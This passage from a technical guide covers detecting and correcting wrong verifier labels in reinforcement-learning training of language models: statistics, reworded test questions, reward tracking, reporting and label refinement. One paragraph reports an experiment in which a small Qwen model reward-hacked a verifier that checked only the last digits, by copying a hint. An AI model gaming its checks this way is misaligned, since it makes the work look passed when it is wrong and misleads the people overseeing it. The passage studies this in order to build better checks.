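With 100 questions in each group and one answer per question, the test detects a true effect of about 16 points four times out of five. Detecting an effect of 5 points would take about 1,000 questions per group. Sampling more answers per question helps less than adding questions, because all the answers to one question share the same label and training history. Dai and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and still had an interval 15 points wide.

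The standard error covers chance differences between questions but not between training runs. Estimating the differences between runs requires training with several seeds, since an early lucky reward can determine whether a model learns a particular label.

Planted labels may also be easier to memorise than real errors, because they are all active, whereas a real key contains typing errors that the model will never reproduce. Or they may be harder to memorise, because real errors are more common on hard questions, where the right answer may start out less likely than the wrong one. If the audit has found enough real errors, the tester can repeat the experiment with them by leaving a random half out of training and keeping the others as they are. Training on corrected labels for that half would overstate memorisation, because a correct label makes the wrong answer less likely and so widens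 the difference between the halves.

### Reworded and altered questions

Restating a trained question in different words helps to show what the model has learned. "In how many ordered ways can 36 be written as a product of two positive whole numbers?" has the same answer as the divisor question, 9. A model that gives the wrong answer, 8, only to the original wording has tied the error to that text, while one that answers 8 to both versions has learned the wrong answer to the underlying problem.

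If a model answers that 36 has 8 divisors, asking about another number helps to detect whether it has learned a false rule. The number 144 has 15 divisors. A model that leaves out the middle one will answer 14, and a model that has attached the stored answer to this kind of question might answer 8. If the model answers 15, it can still count divisors correctly, and its mistake on 36 is an isolated exception.

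The held-out questions need the same rewording, because rewording alone can change accuracy. A model may also give a memorised wrong answer to every paraphrase of a question, so a wrong answer that persists does not prove that the model has learned a general habit.

### Rewards to record during training

Testers can record the average reward separately for questions with verified labels and questions with labels known to be wrong. The first average is the rate at which the model answers correctly, and the second is the rate at which it gives the wrong labels. This gives both rates directly, without the reward bound, whereas a single average over all questions obscures them. A rise in the second rate does not establish memorisation without the held-out comparison, but it appears early enough for testers to stop the run.

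Questions with suspect labels that nobody has checked should have their own reward curve, because a rising reward on them could mean either that the model is learning errors or that the labels were right.

The tester also needs a second reward that is not used in training, such as a verified answer key or a stricter set of tests. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that nobody can tell from the training record alone whether accepted answers are wrong. The questions, the model's answers and the rewards would be the same whether those accepted answers were right or wrong, so a test that used only this record would flag both cases equally often.

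They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but a verifier with a wrong stored label does. Dropping this assumption only adds ways the verdicts could be wrong, so the conclusion still holds. Training logs can still be useful to a tester who has other knowledge. For example, a tester who counts the nine divisors of 36 can see that the stored answer of 8 is wrong, but this takes knowledge of arithmetic that the rewards don't contain.

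An experiment by Moya and colleagues shows how misleading the training reward can be. A small Qwen model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the updates also used an independent check of a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. The original failure was reward hacking rather than memorisation, because copying the hint also worked on new prompts and the model had already copied hints in supervised training before GRPO. An independent check would expose memorised labels in the same way, provided that it covers the training questions.

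The second check also has to be independent in practice, because two checkers that fail on the same answer formats would agree even though both were wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers equivalent to the reference.

### Control runs and test scores

The remaining checks help a tester explain changes in general ability. They can't detect memorisation, but they make the tester less likely to blame wrong labels for a change with another cause, or to miss damage beyond the planted questions.

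| Check | Why it helps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, averaged over several runs | Measures gains and losses that need no labels | A few lucky runs can distort the average |
| Reward for format alone | Measures gains from finishing and formatting answers | Some formatting gains also improve reasoning |
| Pass@k beside pass@1 | Reveals right answers that the model has almost stopped giving | With a large k, rare lucky guesses count as successes |
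| Several seeds | Separates the effect of the labels from chance | Every run shares the same model and questions |
| More than one model family | Models differ in how easily they learn wrong labels | Families may share pretraining data and mistakes |
| Tests newer than the model | Prevents recall of published answers | New tests may be small or differ in difficulty |

Testing a second model family is particularly important because 44 of the 46 model-training studies that Gupta and Joshi count use Qwen.

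Newly generated questions are a common substitute for newly published tests. Mao and colleagues warn that questions generated from a template may still have appeared in a large pretraining corpus. A tester should therefore change the structure of some problems as well as their numbers.

### What to report

The survey by Gupta and Joshi ends with a reporting protocol for research on imperfect verifiers. These are its main items:

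| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its version and settings, how it extracts answers, and which grader produced the final scores |
| Verifier errors | False positive and false negative rates, or Youden's index with an interval, measured on the model's own answers at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic |
| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; pass@1 and pass@k; variation between seeds |
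| Evaluation | More than one model family; random-reward and format-reward runs; recent tests and a check for contamination; results for individual problems |
| Rewards without labels | How many rewards were correct, as well as how many majority answers |
| Data | Audited labels, and the released verdicts and code |

They also advise against treating the entropy of the model's output as a sign of healthy training.

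The protocol is sensible, and measuring errors before and after training is particularly useful because a model's mistakes change as it learns. But researchers could follow every item without finding out whether their model had memorised a label, because the protocol doesn't require them to compare trained and held-out questions. To test this, they should also report the number of visits to each question, how often the model gave each wrong label before training, and how often it gave each one afterwards on trained and held-out questions.

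### Correcting labels during training

The online label refinement method of Yang and colleagues applies these steps to each question.

1. In every epoch t, find the most common answer among the eight rollouts and record its share m_t.
2. After about five epochs, fit a straight line to all the shares so far. Its slope is S_t = Σ(s − s̄)(m_s − m̄) / Σ(s − s̄)², where s runs over the epochs, and s̄ and m̄ are averages.
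3. Check that the slope is above 0.05, meaning that the majority's share has grown by more than five percentage points per epoch.
4. Check that the current majority answer has also been the majority answer most often in the past.
5. If both conditions hold, use the majority answer as the label in this epoch. Otherwise use the original label.

Suppose the stored answer to the divisor question is 8, and the correct answer, 9, appears in 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 of the eight rollouts over the first six epochs. The slope of its share is 0.068 per epoch, so the method starts to reward 9. Plain majority voting doesn't wait for this growth and replaces every label at once.

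The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks when half the labels were wrong.

| Model and training set | Inactive labels, GRPO | With refinement | Active labels, GRPO | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 800 questions | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4,000 questions | 40.5 | 46.1 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.8 | 47.1 | 40.5 | 41.7 |
| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions | 44.2 | 44.9 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

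The gains are large on the 4-billion-parameter model but about one point or less on the other two. The method needs almost no extra computation, because it only counts answers that the model has already written. The score is as sensitive to the slope threshold with active labels as with inactive ones. It was 41.9 at a threshold of 0.05, but 35.4 at 0.025 and 36.8 at 0.075, close to the score without refinement.

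Eight rollouts also give a very noisy estimate of the slope. An answer whose true share stays at 60% would still exceed the threshold over six epochs about one time in nine.

Another weakness of the rule as written is that it starts from the original label in every epoch. Once the majority's share levels off, the slope falls below 0.05 and the old label returns. This does little harm if all eight rollouts now end in 9, since none matches the stored label of 8. But if two still end in 8, they are rewarded for the wrong answer again.

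The method's worst failure occurs when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose 8 is the majority answer to the divisor question, with counts of 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8 among the rollouts. The slope is 0.079 and the history is consistent, so the rule accepts 8 as the label. If 8 was already the stored label, nothing changes and the model continues to memorise it. If the stored label was the mistyped 98, the rule replaces an error the model could not learn with one it can. The rule could also replace a correct 9, although this is less likely because rewards for 9 would have discouraged the model from answering 8.

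Yang and colleagues prove that the replacement labels are usually right, but they assume that the correct answer is more likely than any other. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when a wrong answer is the most likely. More rollouts make the majority vote more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong. With 90% active wrong labels, refinement raised the score from 21.7 to 25.1, hardly better than the untrained model's 24.8.

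*DE-Venus* (2026) describes a stricter version of the method. It also tracks the current label, and replaces it only if the majority answer meets minimum reliability standards and beats the label by a set margin. This should prevent some chance replacements, but a wrong answer with a strong majority would still pass.

A planted-label test could measure how often the rule fails in this way. The tester would plant errors on some questions where the untrained model's majority answer is right and some where it is wrong, then count the correct replacements in each group. Yang and colleagues' overall figure of more than 90% correct can be consistent with a low rate on the second kind of question if such questions are rare.

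### Choosing a remedy

The main remedies need different things, and a tester often won't have all of them.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Re-verifying labels | Experts or a stronger model that can find the right answers | Expensive, and the checker may share the key's mistakes |
| Early stopping | A validation set with trusted answers | Test scores can rise while the model memorises labels |
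| Fewer epochs | More questions, if the amount of training is to stay the same | Common mistakes can earn rewards on the first visit |
| Online label refinement | Several epochs, and a right answer that is gaining ground | Reinforces a confident wrong majority |

Re-verifying the labels is the best choice where it is affordable, because it removes the cause. Zhu and Kang's Text2SQL experiment is the strongest evidence for this. If there is too little money to check everything, the audit before training can show which problems to check first. Gupta and Joshi report that in majority-vote training, buying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when they chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. Some of the budget should still go to random checks, because the audit can miss mistakes that the model and the answer key share.

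Early stopping takes little effort and can limit general damage from wrong labels, but it is a weak defence against memorisation. The model trained on a single question learned that question's wrong answer, 12.8, while its test scores were still rising. A better stopping signal would be how often the model gives wrong answers to planted or audited questions.

Training on new questions instead of repeating old ones gives the model fewer chances to be rewarded for matching each wrong label, and the extra questions can also help it find the right answers. This conflicts with online refinement, which needs about five epochs before it replaces any labels, so a three-epoch run would end before refinement began.

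Methods from supervised learning don't necessarily work in reinforcement learning. One common method trains on the examples with the smallest loss, assuming their labels are probably right. When Yang and colleagues tried it with half the labels wrong and active, the average score fell from 35.5 to 18.1. In GRPO, a question can have a small loss because every rollout failed, so the method selected many questions that provided no training signal.

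If the test finds that a model has memorised wrong labels, pass@k on those questions, scored against the right answers, can help decide whether to continue training or return to an earlier checkpoint. If the right answer has fallen to 5% of samples, pass@32 is still about 81%, and about a third of groups of eight rollouts will contain the right answer, so correcting the label and continuing to train may be enough. If the right answer has fallen to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups will contain it, and it would be better to return to an earlier checkpoint and correct the label there.
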